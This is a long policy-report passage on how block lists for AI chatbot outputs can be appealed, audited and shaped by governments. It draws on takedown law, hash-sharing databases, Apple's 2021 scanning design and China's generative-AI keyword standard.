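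| Who | What they lose | How they might find out |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant who asks about him | An answer | From a refusal message, if the chatbot gives one |
| A surveyor with the same name | Answers about her own work | By testing the chatbot |
| The reporter who covered his trial | Readers who would have found her article through the chatbot | Perhaps from a puzzled reader |
| The public | A warning before they rent from him | Probably never |

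The tenant, the surveyor and the reporter could not use a DMCA counter-notice, which must identify the removed material and give its former location. The tenant's answer never had a location, and the reporter's article is still online. The NO FAKES Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would accept a counter-notice only from "the party that placed the applicable material on the online service". In legal terms, all three lack standing, the right to bring a complaint. A user who pastes in her own essay for editing and gets a refusal comes closest to an uploader, because she supplied the text.

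### YouTube's disputes in 2025

YouTube tells uploaders about Content ID claims, so its record gives some idea of how appeals work when people know what has happened to them. In 2025, according to TorrentFreak, uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of 2,502,941,368 claims (0.51%) and won 67.42% of the disputes. The claims that failed when challenged therefore came to:

**12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.7 million, or 0.35% of all claims**

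This 0.35% isn't Content ID's error rate, because nobody tested the other 2.49 billion claims. If 1% of those were wrong, that would be about 25 million more bad claims, nearly three times the number that failed.

Uploaders have reasons not to dispute a bad claim, which EFF described after YouTube published its figures for early 2021. The claimant can respond to a dispute with a formal removal notice, which can lead to a copyright strike, and a creator with enough strikes can lose the whole channel. One music reviewer accepted every claim to avoid months of argument, and lost most or all of the direct income from the videos. EFF campaigns against this kind of filtering and relied on what creators told it, so its account helps explain why people might not dispute a claim but doesn't show how many hold back.

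In *Out of Tune*, an early summary of the Content ID audit described above, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert blame "copyright trolls" for the wrongful claims they found. The missing figure is the share of all claims that are wrong, and the audit can't supply it either, because it measured how often free recordings attract a claim.

Some of the 8.7 million failed claims may have been valid. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that a dispute counts as a win for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days. A record company might ignore a dispute over a video that earns a few cents. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study by Berkowitz (2023) of 29 claims, in which the claimants released eight and let the other 21 expire. The sample is tiny, but if it is typical, claimants lose mostly because they don't respond.

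Few claimants on YouTube persist when doing so becomes expensive. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders who appealed after a claimant rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. In 10,698 cases, neither side gave way, so YouTube reinstated the video and left the claimant to sue. Fewer than 1% of those cases led to a lawsuit. The rule for what happens when a claimant stops responding therefore probably determines the outcome of far more cases than judges do, and a block list needs such a rule too.

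### Counter-notices in US law

Under the DMCA, an uploader who sends a counter-notice must wait at least ten business days for the material to be restored, even if the uploader is plainly right. That is too long for a video about next week's election. The NO FAKES Act would make it harder to contest a removal than to request one. The person who reports a digital replica could sign electronically, while the person who posted it would have to sign on paper in front of a notary and briefly explain why the material is lawful. The service would also send the complainant a copy of the counter-notice, including the poster's address and telephone number, so an anonymous satirist might give up the video rather than be identified.

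Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that removed material goes back up if nobody sues within 14 days. But the bill only lets a service restore the material after at least 14 days if it "opts to", so a cautious company could leave a lawful parody offline permanently.

#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law in May 2025 and covers intimate images, including realistic fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act provides no counter-notice process and doesn't require the platform to notify the person who posted the image.

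The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the deadline on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) announced a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged victims to use it. The site has no similar way for people to report that their lawful pictures have been removed. The agency's chairman had written to 15 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and X but not OpenAI or Anthropic, to remind them of the deadline.

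Platforms have a strong incentive to remove whatever people report. The FTC warns businesses of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, while the Act protects them from lawsuits over good-faith removals even if the image turns out to be lawful. Suppose a platform is 95% sure a request is bogus. If the FTC punished every violation, leaving the image up would carry an expected penalty of 5% of $53,088, or about $2,650, while removing it would carry none. However, the Act's protection applies only when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent.

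The Act is poorly suited to an image generator that shows a fake only to the user who asked for it. A removal request must concern an image "published on the covered platform", and showing an image to one user may not count as publishing it. The victim could have copies removed from social media but might not be able to use the Act to stop the generator from making more.

### Appeals under EU law

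Article 17 of the DSA requires a host that restricts something a user has posted to explain why and say whether software made the decision. Under Article 20, an online platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't leave decisions on them entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay little or nothing, but the body can't force the platform to obey.

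These appeals change many decisions. The European Commission counted 165 million decisions that users had appealed through platforms' own systems. The platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30%. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

One of these bodies, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, reported a much higher rate. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) counted more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, over three-quarters of them against the platform. But Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* says the decisions against the platform include cases the user won because the platform never sent the disputed content. A high rate may therefore partly reflect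 uncooperative platforms. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* adds that the bodies began work at different times and report on different periods, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Missing evidence remained a problem as the number of cases grew. According to RTÉ, the centre received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and decided more than 10,000, but apparently examined the content in only about 3,000 of those. The disputes it accepted that year included account suspensions, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), and these are especially difficult to review. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the necessary material in the vast majority of cases. A chatbot's operator could easily have the same problem, because the filter may destroy the only copy of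 a blocked answer.

The DSA allows appeals from people who report content as well as from people who post it. According to Euronews (2026), the centre reviewed 1,400 platform decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. An appeal system for a block list should likewise be open to Hood if the operator refuses his entry, and to users who object to the entry.

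Chatbot users can't rely on these rights yet. Articles 20 and 21 bind online platforms, but the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Article 17 covers every hosting service, but only for restrictions on information the user provided, and a chatbot's answer comes from the model.

#### Poland v. Parliament

The EU's highest court has considered what safeguards an automatic filter needs. Under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive (a different law from the DSA), large sharing platforms are liable for unlicensed uploads unless, among other things, they make "best efforts" to block works that rights holders have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to filter uploads and so violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that the rule restricted expression but upheld it because of safeguards such as these:

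- A filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. One that might not do so would be incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Users keep their rights to quotation, criticism, parody and similar uses.
- Rights holders must first supply the relevant and necessary information about their works.
- The law can't require a platform to block material if it would have to make its own independent assessment to decide whether the material is unlawful.
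- Users must have a quick and effective way to complain. Rights holders must justify their requests, and a person must review decisions to block.

The court treated complaints as an additional protection for when a filter makes a mistake despite the other safeguards. By that reasoning, a developer couldn't justify a crude name filter by adding an appeal button. The judgment concerns platforms that share users' uploads, so it doesn't bind chatbots, but its fourth safeguard suits them well. Software can check whether an answer repeats a whole verse of a song, but a disputed defamation claim needs the kind of assessment the court didn't want to impose on platforms.

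Germany's law implementing the directive goes further by generally presuming a use is lawful if the upload combines less than half of a work with other material and uses no more than 15 seconds of audio or video or 160 characters of text. The upload normally stays online while the rights holder complains, and the platform has a week to decide. A block list could similarly let short quotations through until a reviewer has heard the objection.

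### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Time limit | Who has to justify what | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA | Restoration 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice | The uploader swears that the removal was a mistake; the complainant must then sue | The material stays down |
| Content ID | 30 days for the claimant to answer a dispute, then 7 to answer an appeal | The claimant must eventually file a formal removal request | YouTube holds any advertising revenue for the winner |
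| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal within 48 hours | The person depicted states a good-faith belief; the poster has no formal reply | The image stays down |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | At least 14 days before restoration | The poster explains why the material is lawful, before a notary | The material stays down and may never return |
| DSA | Normally up to 90 days for an outside body | The platform gives reasons and the user challenges them | The restriction usually continues |
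| Copyright Directive | "Without undue delay" | The rights holder justifies the block | Depends on national law |

Content ID holds the money a disputed video earns until the dispute is resolved. This is the fairest interim arrangement here, because neither side profits from delay. A block list has nothing similar to hold, since the chatbot either gives the answer or doesn't.

### Whether to block first or hear first

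The case for blocking before a hearing is strongest for sexual images. In October 2023, two high school students found that classmates had used "nudify" tools to turn photographs from the two students' social media into fake explicit pictures. Their families' campaign helped produce the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If a platform had spent two weeks hearing from the classmates, other pupils could have saved and shared copies that a later removal would not have reached. A generator makes this worse because it can produce new pictures during the hearing. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has argued that with AI "anyone can be targeted", and that the Act gives the agency an effective tool to protect children.

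Free-speech advocates worry that people will use the same procedure to remove other material. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that such images cause serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The objection has force because a false request gets the same quick result as a true one, and a poster with no right of reply can't correct the mistake. A politician could report an embarrassing but lawful photograph just before an election and keep it off the platform until after the vote, even if the platform restored it a month later.

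The two sides are weighing different mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a request is valid, *H* the daily harm from leaving a valid request unanswered, and *L* the daily loss from blocking something lawful. Blocking first does less expected harm when:

**p × H > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (H + L)**

Suppose a reviewer judges that a day of a model producing fake sexual images of someone is 20 times as bad as a day of wrongly refusing to produce them. Blocking first then makes sense if the request has more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being valid. For the landlord, suppose hiding a real conviction is four times as bad as repeating a false one for another day. The operator should then block first only if it is more than 80% sure that he is telling the truth. Nobody can measure *H* and *L* precisely, and people will disagree about them, but the formula shows why a single rule for every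 entry would be a mistake.

An operator could therefore block sexual images of real people and private home addresses immediately, and hear objections afterwards. For an accusation of wrongdoing, it should normally check the evidence first, which took only an afternoon in Dervla Quennington's invented case. If the check will take longer, the chatbot could in the meantime repeat the accusation only with a link to a supporting source. This would stop most fabrications without hiding a real conviction.

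### An appeal procedure for a model

None of these laws gives the tenant, the surveyor or the reporter a usable appeal. A developer could offer one voluntarily:

1. **Name the type of entry.** The refusal should tell the user, for example, that a privacy, copyright or accuracy entry stopped the answer, and give a reference number and a link to the appeal form. If the filter rewrites an answer instead of stopping it, the user should get the same notice. The operator saves the prompt and the original answer, with the user's permission, so that a reviewer can see what happened.
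2. **Accept appeals from anyone affected.** That includes the user, people with the same name, and writers whose work the entry hides. A library or press-freedom group could appeal for the public. Someone who never saw a refusal could send a prompt that triggers one. Nobody should need a notary, and the registrant shouldn't receive the appellant's name or address.
3. **Set a deadline.** Staff who didn't approve the entry decide within seven days, and the registrant can respond during that time. Appeals about elections or other urgent events get an answer within 48 hours.
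4. **Provide an independent reviewer.** Either side can take the decision to an outside body, which has another 14 days. The developer pays a fixed fee per case, whoever wins, and agrees in advance to obey the ruling. The reviewer sees the entry, the evidence and the saved answer, and can narrow an entry as well as delete it.
5. **Restore by default.** If the registrant doesn't defend the entry, or the developer or reviewer misses a deadline, the operator suspends the disputed part. Sexual images, private addresses and safety entries are exceptions and stay blocked until the reviewer rules.

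Suppose a reporter asks the chatbot whether Quennington was struck off. The correct answer is that she wasn't, but the filter misclassifies this denial as the accusation and blocks it. The reporter sees that an accuracy entry caused the block and appeals in one sentence. Staff run the prompt with the filter on and off, find the error and narrow the entry so that denials get through. Quennington is unlikely to object, since the block was hiding the answer that clears her.

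The notice does reveal some information, because a privacy refusal in reply to a question about a named person suggests that somebody with that name asked for a block. But ChatGPT's unexplained error messages revealed nearly as much, and users came up with theories about the Rothschilds to explain them. The notice would also show someone trying to evade the filter which type of entry stopped them, though they could already tell that they had been blocked.

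Cost is a more serious objection. The hypothetical chatbot described earlier blocked 109,499 outputs a day. If users appealed at the rate at which uploaders dispute Content ID claims, the operator would receive about 560 appeals a day. At 20 minutes per appeal, the operator would need about 23 full-time reviewers. A large developer could afford them, but a small one might not. Many appeals would concern the same few entries, so staff could group them and fix each entry once.

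Restoring answers by default can be unfair to a registrant who didn't reply because they were ill or had changed email address. The operator should try a second means of contact before suspending an entry, and reinstate it quickly if the registrant returns with evidence. For a private person like Hood, it should also reread the original file before treating silence as a concession. A company with thousands of entries has less excuse for missing a deadline, and if it won't take a few minutes to defend an entry, the operator should restore the answers that entry blocked.

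## Reporting on and auditing lists that the public cannot read

An appeal can correct one bad entry after somebody notices it. But finding a careless registrant, or a whole subject that a chatbot has stopped discussing, usually requires seeing the entire list, and most operators keep their lists secret.

Some entries don't need secrecy. It is well known that SpongeBob belongs to a studio, so a developer could publish its entries for film characters without hurting anyone, and an actor who joins the Human Consent Registry wants AI companies to know her choice. But publishing Brian Hood's entry would repeat the accusation he wanted to stop, and a public list of web pages showing child sexual abuse would serve as a directory for people looking for them. Even hashes are risky to publish because, although it is very hard to turn a hash back into a picture, an offender could hash his own files,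 see which ones are on the list and alter them until they no longer match.

The price of secrecy is that the people a list silences can't check it.

### Australia's leaked blacklist

In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the secret web blacklist of the Australian Communications and Media Authority. The government was then proposing an internet filter for all Australians, and described the list mainly as covering child abuse and extreme violence.

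The leaked list contained 2,395 web pages, according to Packet Storm's *WikiLeaks Exposes Australian Web Blacklist*. Many showed child abuse or extreme violence, but the list also included ordinary pornography, poker sites, YouTube videos and the website of a dog-boarding kennel. Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked* reported that two bus companies, a tour operator and several Wikipedia entries were also on the list, and that the government had understated the number of banned pages by more than 1,000.

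The list also included the website of a dentist's office in Queensland. The government denied that the leaked list was ACMA's, but *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009) reports that the office manager told the Associated Press ACMA had confirmed her site's inclusion. The site was most likely listed because of an old hack. More than a year earlier, someone had temporarily redirected its visitors to an adult website, and the office had immediately changed internet provider, according to redOrbit's *Concern Over Alleged ‘Internet Blacklist’ In Australia*. An expiry date, or a review after a month, would probably have removed the site from the list.

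Jocelyn Ashcroft, who ran a consultancy for school canteens, had the opposite experience. Her site was on the leaked list, but ACMA told her that it was not on the real one. She had no way to check, so she didn't know whether to believe this. ACMA may well have been telling the truth. The leak reportedly came from a company that sold web filters, and the company might have kept expired entries or added its own. That could also explain some of the extra thousand pages.

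ACMA also threatened fines of $11,000 a day for linking to a page on its blacklist. ZDNet's *Wikileaks spills ACMA blacklist* describes a notice that gave the host of Whirlpool, a discussion forum, 24 hours to respond after a member posted such a link. Because the list was secret, the member could hardly have checked beforehand whether the page was on it.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, noted in *answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist* that the list's legal scope had always been wider than the government's rhetoric suggested. It also predicted that any future list would leak. Leaks would be a practical problem for a registry shared by many AI developers, since every company with a readable copy is another possible source.

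### Who admits an entry to a shared list

Shared hash lists reduce that risk because members receive codes instead of pictures or addresses. The table describes four such lists, using figures from the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC); *All-time hash data* from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF); *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) from the UK Safer Internet Centre; and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT, 2025), an industry body.

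| List | Size | Who adds entries | Check before an entry goes live | How an entry comes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, child abuse images | Over 12.1 million hashes, shared with 78 companies (end of 2025) | NCMEC's analysts | At least three reviews | NCMEC removes it; the annual report describes no route for outsiders |
| IWF, child abuse images | 3,224,085 hashes, with 54 members subscribed (end of 2025) | IWF's assessors, partly from a UK police database | A person grades each file, and a separate team checks the grading | The IWF removes it, after its own review or a complaint |
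| StopNCII, adults' intimate images | 2 million images (November 2025) | The person in the picture | None | The person withdraws the case |
| GIFCT, terrorist material | About 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items (end of 2024) | Member companies | The contributing company applies shared criteria | The contributing company removes it |

The number of hashes is a poor guide to the number of pictures, as GIFCT's two figures illustrate. A single video can produce many hashes if people share slightly different versions of it.

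NCMEC's list has had the most thorough outside check. In 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix, a content moderation company, to review every unique file then on the list, a total of 538,922 images and videos. Concentrix trained nine moderators, who worked in NCMEC's secure offices and checked each file twice against the US legal definition of child pornography (Concentrix, 2024). They objected to 59 files, about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

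The result is reassuring, but the moderators spent little time on each file. Reviewing every file twice meant nearly 1.1 million reviews in eight weeks, and Concentrix states that moderators spent 40% to 65% of their week reviewing. Assuming eight-hour days, reviews averaged roughly four to six seconds, though 60% of the files were videos. That is enough time to recognise blatant abuse or an innocent holiday photo but not to settle a doubtful age, so the audit is better evidence about gross errors than borderline ones. It also didn't test how accurately companies match the hashes against their users' files.

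The IWF's assessors can use police intelligence to confirm an older teenager's age when they can't judge it from the picture alone. Its appeals process has a weaker record. The IWF reversed its decision on the Wikipedia page in 2008, but *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) cites a 2013 human rights audit that found the appeals process "insufficiently robust".

StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs, can't review requests because it never receives the pictures. The software computes a hash on the victim's phone or computer and sends only the hash. SWGfL says that a participating platform that finds a match sends the image to its moderators, who act only if it breaks the platform's rules. A politician who registered an embarrassing but fully clothed photograph should therefore gain nothing, provided that the moderators do look. This arrangement makes sense when handing over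 the evidence would itself hurt the registrant. NCMEC's similar service for pictures of people under 18, Take It Down, received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025.

Only victims currently supply entries to StopNCII, but Meta may also do so. Meta told SWGfL that it would soon share hashes of intimate images it had removed from its own apps.

GIFCT's list is harder to define than the others. It began in 2016 with material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list covering al-Qaida and ISIS, and later took in attackers' videos, manifestos and propaganda from other groups. About 91% of its hashes are labelled by type of behaviour, and 76% of those labels are "glorification of terrorist acts". Reasonable people disagree about what counts as glorification far more often than about what counts as child abuse. A contributing company may delete a hash once it no longer keeps the original file,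 but it doesn't have to, so an entry can stay on the list after the only copy that would let anyone check it is gone.

### Content cartels

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for platforms that remove material together without adequate oversight. She doesn't object to all cooperation. When the messaging service Telegram expelled ISIS accounts, they moved to smaller services, first Riot and then TamTam. Small companies can't easily build their own detection tools, and without help they may use something cruder. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with ISIS propagandists. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but he found a less drastic method by joining GIFCT.

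Sharing spreads mistakes in the same way. In April 2019 a French government unit told the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a page of Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. The Archive was the only recipient and could see that this was absurd. If an equally bad entry went into a shared database, every member with a copy of the item would have to notice the mistake separately. At the end of 2024, 24 GIFCT members had connected to its database or were connecting. If the item appeared on all 24 services, all of them would remove it if nobody checked, and two or three would still remove it on average if each had a 90% chance of catching the error.

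GIFCT replies that adding a hash triggers no automatic action. Each company decides how to handle a match under its own rules and can record whether it agrees with the entry. Douek anticipated the first point, arguing that most small companies lack the time to check individual matches.

GIFCT's numbers partly support her. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of its hashes had any feedback from other members. Nearly all of that feedback was agreement, but that is little evidence about the other 98%. GIFCT has tried to improve the database. Members deleted enough old hashes in 2024 to reduce the total slightly, and outside researchers led a review of the entry criteria. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* said that GIFCT would implement the researchers' recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. But GIFCT's figures for 2024 include no measured error rate comparable to NCMEC's.

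Douek also thinks GIFCT measured the wrong thing. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, members announced they had added over 800 hashes. Outsiders couldn't tell whether these included news reports that used short clips of the attacker's video. Reporting the number of hashes rewards companies for adding entries, accurate or not. She wants independent audits and a central remedy, so that a user who wins a challenge on one platform doesn't have to repeat it on all the others.

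The question now extends beyond social media. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, along with GitHub, TikTok and four others, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Membership doesn't oblige a company to connect to the database. If AI developers started sharing block-list entries, they would also need Douek's central remedy.

### Apple's two-jurisdiction rule

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known child abuse images in photographs that people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. US law prevented Apple from holding the original images, so it could not check the hashes that child safety organisations supplied. Apple (2021) openly assumed that an organisation might include an innocent picture by mistake or because a government had forced it to. Its design worked as follows:

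1. At least two child safety organisations, under different governments, would each give Apple a list of hashes.
2. Apple would keep a hash only if organisations in two jurisdictions had submitted it.
3. Apple would encrypt the resulting list and build the same copy into every iPhone's operating system. It would also publish a root hash, a short code computed from the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their own phone.
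4. An outside auditor could confirm that the list contained only the overlap, without seeing any pictures.
5. Apple would be unable to read any match until an account had about 30 of them. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies before reporting anyone.

A government that wanted to find people with a certain protest photograph would therefore have to get it onto a foreign organisation's list as well as its own. Apple's reviewers were a further obstacle because, according to Apple's explanation quoted by 9to5Mac, they would confirm only whether a matching picture showed child abuse, so adding the photograph would have no effect unless somebody coerced the reviewers too.

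The threshold of 30 guarded against accidental matches. Apple had tested 100 million innocent photographs and found three false matches, but it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, an account with a million innocent photographs would have about one false match.

The two-jurisdiction rule is weaker if the organisations exchange material, because one could copy a mistake from the other and the overlap would then look like independent confirmation. Friendly governments could also cooperate to get an entry onto both lists. The rule reduces protection somewhat, since Apple would have discarded a genuine abuse image that only one jurisdiction's organisations had found.

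Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after privacy groups and security researchers objected that a government could later demand searches for other kinds of picture, and abandoned it in December 2022. The rule would suit a model's block list for images that are illegal almost everywhere. It would not have helped Hood, because no second organisation in another country would have had his complaint. The published root hash is easier to reuse. A developer could publish one for its block list each month, and an auditor who saw the list later could tell whether anyone had altered it in the meantime.

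### Proofs about a hidden list

Apple's auditor would have checked how Apple combined the lists. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed ways for the public to check more. They were working on systems like Apple's, in which a service finds listed images without seeing people's other files or revealing the list. Their methods provide three kinds of assurance:

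- **Approval.** Outside groups, such as child safety organisations, inspect the hash set and certify it. Users can verify that the encrypted list in use is the one the groups approved.
- **Absence.** The service proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is.
- **Eventual notice.** A user whose innocent file matched by mistake finds out after a delay, even if the service would prefer to keep quiet.

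A simplified version of the proof of absence needs only arithmetic. Suppose three listed pictures have the hashes 2, 3 and 8, and the service has a secret number, 7.

1. The service raises each hash to the power of 7, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. For 2, that is 128 ÷ 23, which leaves 13. The hashes 3 and 8 give 2 and 12.
2. It publishes the scrambled list: 13, 2, 12. With numbers as large as those in real systems, nobody can feasibly work back to the secret or the hashes.
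3. A newspaper asks whether its photograph, with the hash 6, is on the list. The service performs the same calculation and publishes the answer, 3.
4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics which demonstrates that it used the same secret number without disclosing it.
5. Anyone can see that 3 is not on the scrambled list. Different hashes always give different results here, so the photograph's hash is not on the original list either.

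The newspaper now has a denial it can verify for itself, which Ashcroft lacked in 2009. But it has to know which picture to ask about. The proof covers one hash, so an edited copy of the photograph with a different hash could still be listed. The service would also have to limit the proofs to pictures that are clearly lawful, or offenders would use them to test their own files.

When a group certifies a list, a valid signature proves that the group approved it, but not that the group checked it carefully or acted freely. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust a hash set.

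These proofs would work for a list of exact names. OpenAI could have used one to show a sceptical user that a particular professor was not on its list. The proofs would work badly for an entry like Dervla Quennington's, which a language model interprets, because a developer could prove which instructions the model receives but not how it will apply them to the next answer.

### Lumen, the DSA database and AI developers' reports

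Cryptography can confirm that a list is the one somebody approved. To find out whether registrants behave honestly, researchers need the requests themselves.

Google and some other companies send copies of the takedown notices they receive to Lumen, an archive based at Harvard. The archive's weakness is that sending them is voluntary. A typical record names the sender, the recipient and the work, and identifies the pages complained about. Lumen hides the full web addresses from casual visitors so that the archive doesn't become a guide to pirated films, but it gives researchers wider access. Tewari used that detail to discover the backdated articles.

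The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when restricting their content. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to the European Commission, which publishes them in a database. The statements include the type of restriction and its legal or contractual ground but not the content, so a researcher can count removals for defamation but can't judge whether any of them was right.

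ChatGPT's blocks don't have to appear there, because the Commission classed it as a search engine. Once its extra obligations as a very large search engine begin in January 2027, it must publish a moderation report every six months and pay for an independent audit each year. Those reports may still omit the block list, because the law's definition of content moderation also covers only information that users provide.

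AI developers' voluntary reports have the same gap. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government demands for user data and on their reports to NCMEC, but no major developer appears to publish how many outsiders have asked it to block an output, or how many requests it granted. The closest disclosure is OpenAI's remark to Zittrain that its list held a "tiny number" of names. Web companies disclose more. Automattic has published 25 twice-yearly reports on outside requests, and Cloudflare reports on how it handles complaints about its customers' websites. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* also mentions a public list of things the company has never done and would fight in court.

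A large number can mislead if nobody explains where it came from. In 2025, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports that involved generative AI. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data, and those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Only about 182,000 of the rest concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

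Outsiders can catch some errors by comparing two organisations' figures for the same thing. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) examined the accuracy of disclosures by 15 technology firms and two non-profits that deal with child exploitation. A company's count of the reports it sent to NCMEC should match NCMEC's count of the reports it received from that company. A shared registry and the developers using it could also publish counts that outsiders can compare.

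### What a useful report would contain

A block-list report can protect registrants by giving totals instead of names, and by writing "fewer than ten" where a small number might identify someone. An auditor should still see the full entries and their evidence in a secure room, as Concentrix did, but wouldn't have to read all of them. With a random sample of 2,000 entries, the auditor could estimate an error rate of 5% to within about one percentage point, and could spend half an hour on each entry instead of a few seconds.

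| Figure | What readers could learn from it | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received, granted, narrowed and refused, by type | Whether the developer approves almost everything | Compare with counts from registrants or a shared registry |
| Entries added, expired and removed | Whether the list only ever grows | An auditor compares the lists behind successive root hashes |
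| Share of entries from the ten largest registrants | Whether a few companies dominate the list | An auditor groups linked accounts |
| Entries copied from a shared list | How far another organisation's mistake could spread | Compare with the shared list's own records |
| Answers blocked or altered, by type of entry | Which entries affect users most | An auditor inspects the filter's logs |
| Share of sampled blocks that were wrong, with the margin of error | How much lawful output the list removes | An auditor judges a fresh random sample |
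| Share of sampled entries without adequate evidence | How many false entries got past the reviewers | An auditor rereads the files and contacts whoever issued the documents |
| Appeals, reversals and typical waiting time | Whether complaining is worth the effort | Compare with the independent reviewer's figures |
| Typical age of a bad entry at removal | How long mistakes last | An auditor traces a sample from approval to removal |

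## Entries ordered or requested by governments

A film studio that wants an entry on a block list can ask for it or sue. A government can also change the law, open an investigation or cut off the whole service, so a developer may think twice before refusing even a polite email from an official. Governments have used or proposed four routes:

| Route | Who chooses the entries | What a developer risks by refusing | Example |
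|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword duty | The developer, within categories that the state defines | Trouble registering its service | China's standard for generative AI |
| Order on a specific output | A court or regulator | A penalty, or a block on the service | Turkey's order against Grok's posts |
| Informal request | An official | Officially, nothing | An email from a US agency |
| Approved list | National authorities, perhaps with a judge's approval | Depends on whether the law makes the list compulsory | The EU's proposed database of child abuse material |

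### China's keyword library

China's current rules are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on November 1, 2025. It describes three collections that a company should prepare:

- **A keyword library** of at least 10,000 terms, which the company updates at least once a week.
- **Questions the model must refuse.** The company needs at least 500, covering every language and medium the service offers, and updates them monthly.
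- **Questions the model must not refuse.** The minimum is again 500, with monthly updates.

The keywords and the must-refuse questions cover 17 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The other nine are forms of discrimination. A company needs at least 200 keywords for each of the first eight risks and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, and the company can distribute the other 7,500 keywords as it likes.

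The instructions for building the library list subjects but not specific words, so each company has to guess which words the authorities would want included. A nervous company could protect itself by refusing anything about politics. The must-answer questions, an official version of the overblocking test described earlier, check for this. They cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

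Companies use keywords for more than blocking answers. The standard mentions using them to filter training data and check what users type. For a model that runs on a phone or another device, the standard also requires technology such as a keyword library to review the output.

The standard is formally a recommendation, and the minimum sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". But it supports the official registration of services that could shape public opinion, so a company launching a public chatbot can't easily ignore it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

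### What Chinese models refuse to answer

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measured how often four Chinese models explicitly refused English questions about China and about foreign subjects:

| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

General caution about politics could explain much of Doubao's behaviour, but not that of the other three, which answered most of the foreign questions.

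*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found far lower rates. It tracked several models from July to September 2025, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Its refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and suffering under communist rule. The rates probably differ mostly because the studies asked different mixes of questions, so someone using DeepSeek for homework might never notice a block.

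Some of the blocking seems to happen outside the model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, much as ChatGPT did with the name David Mayer.

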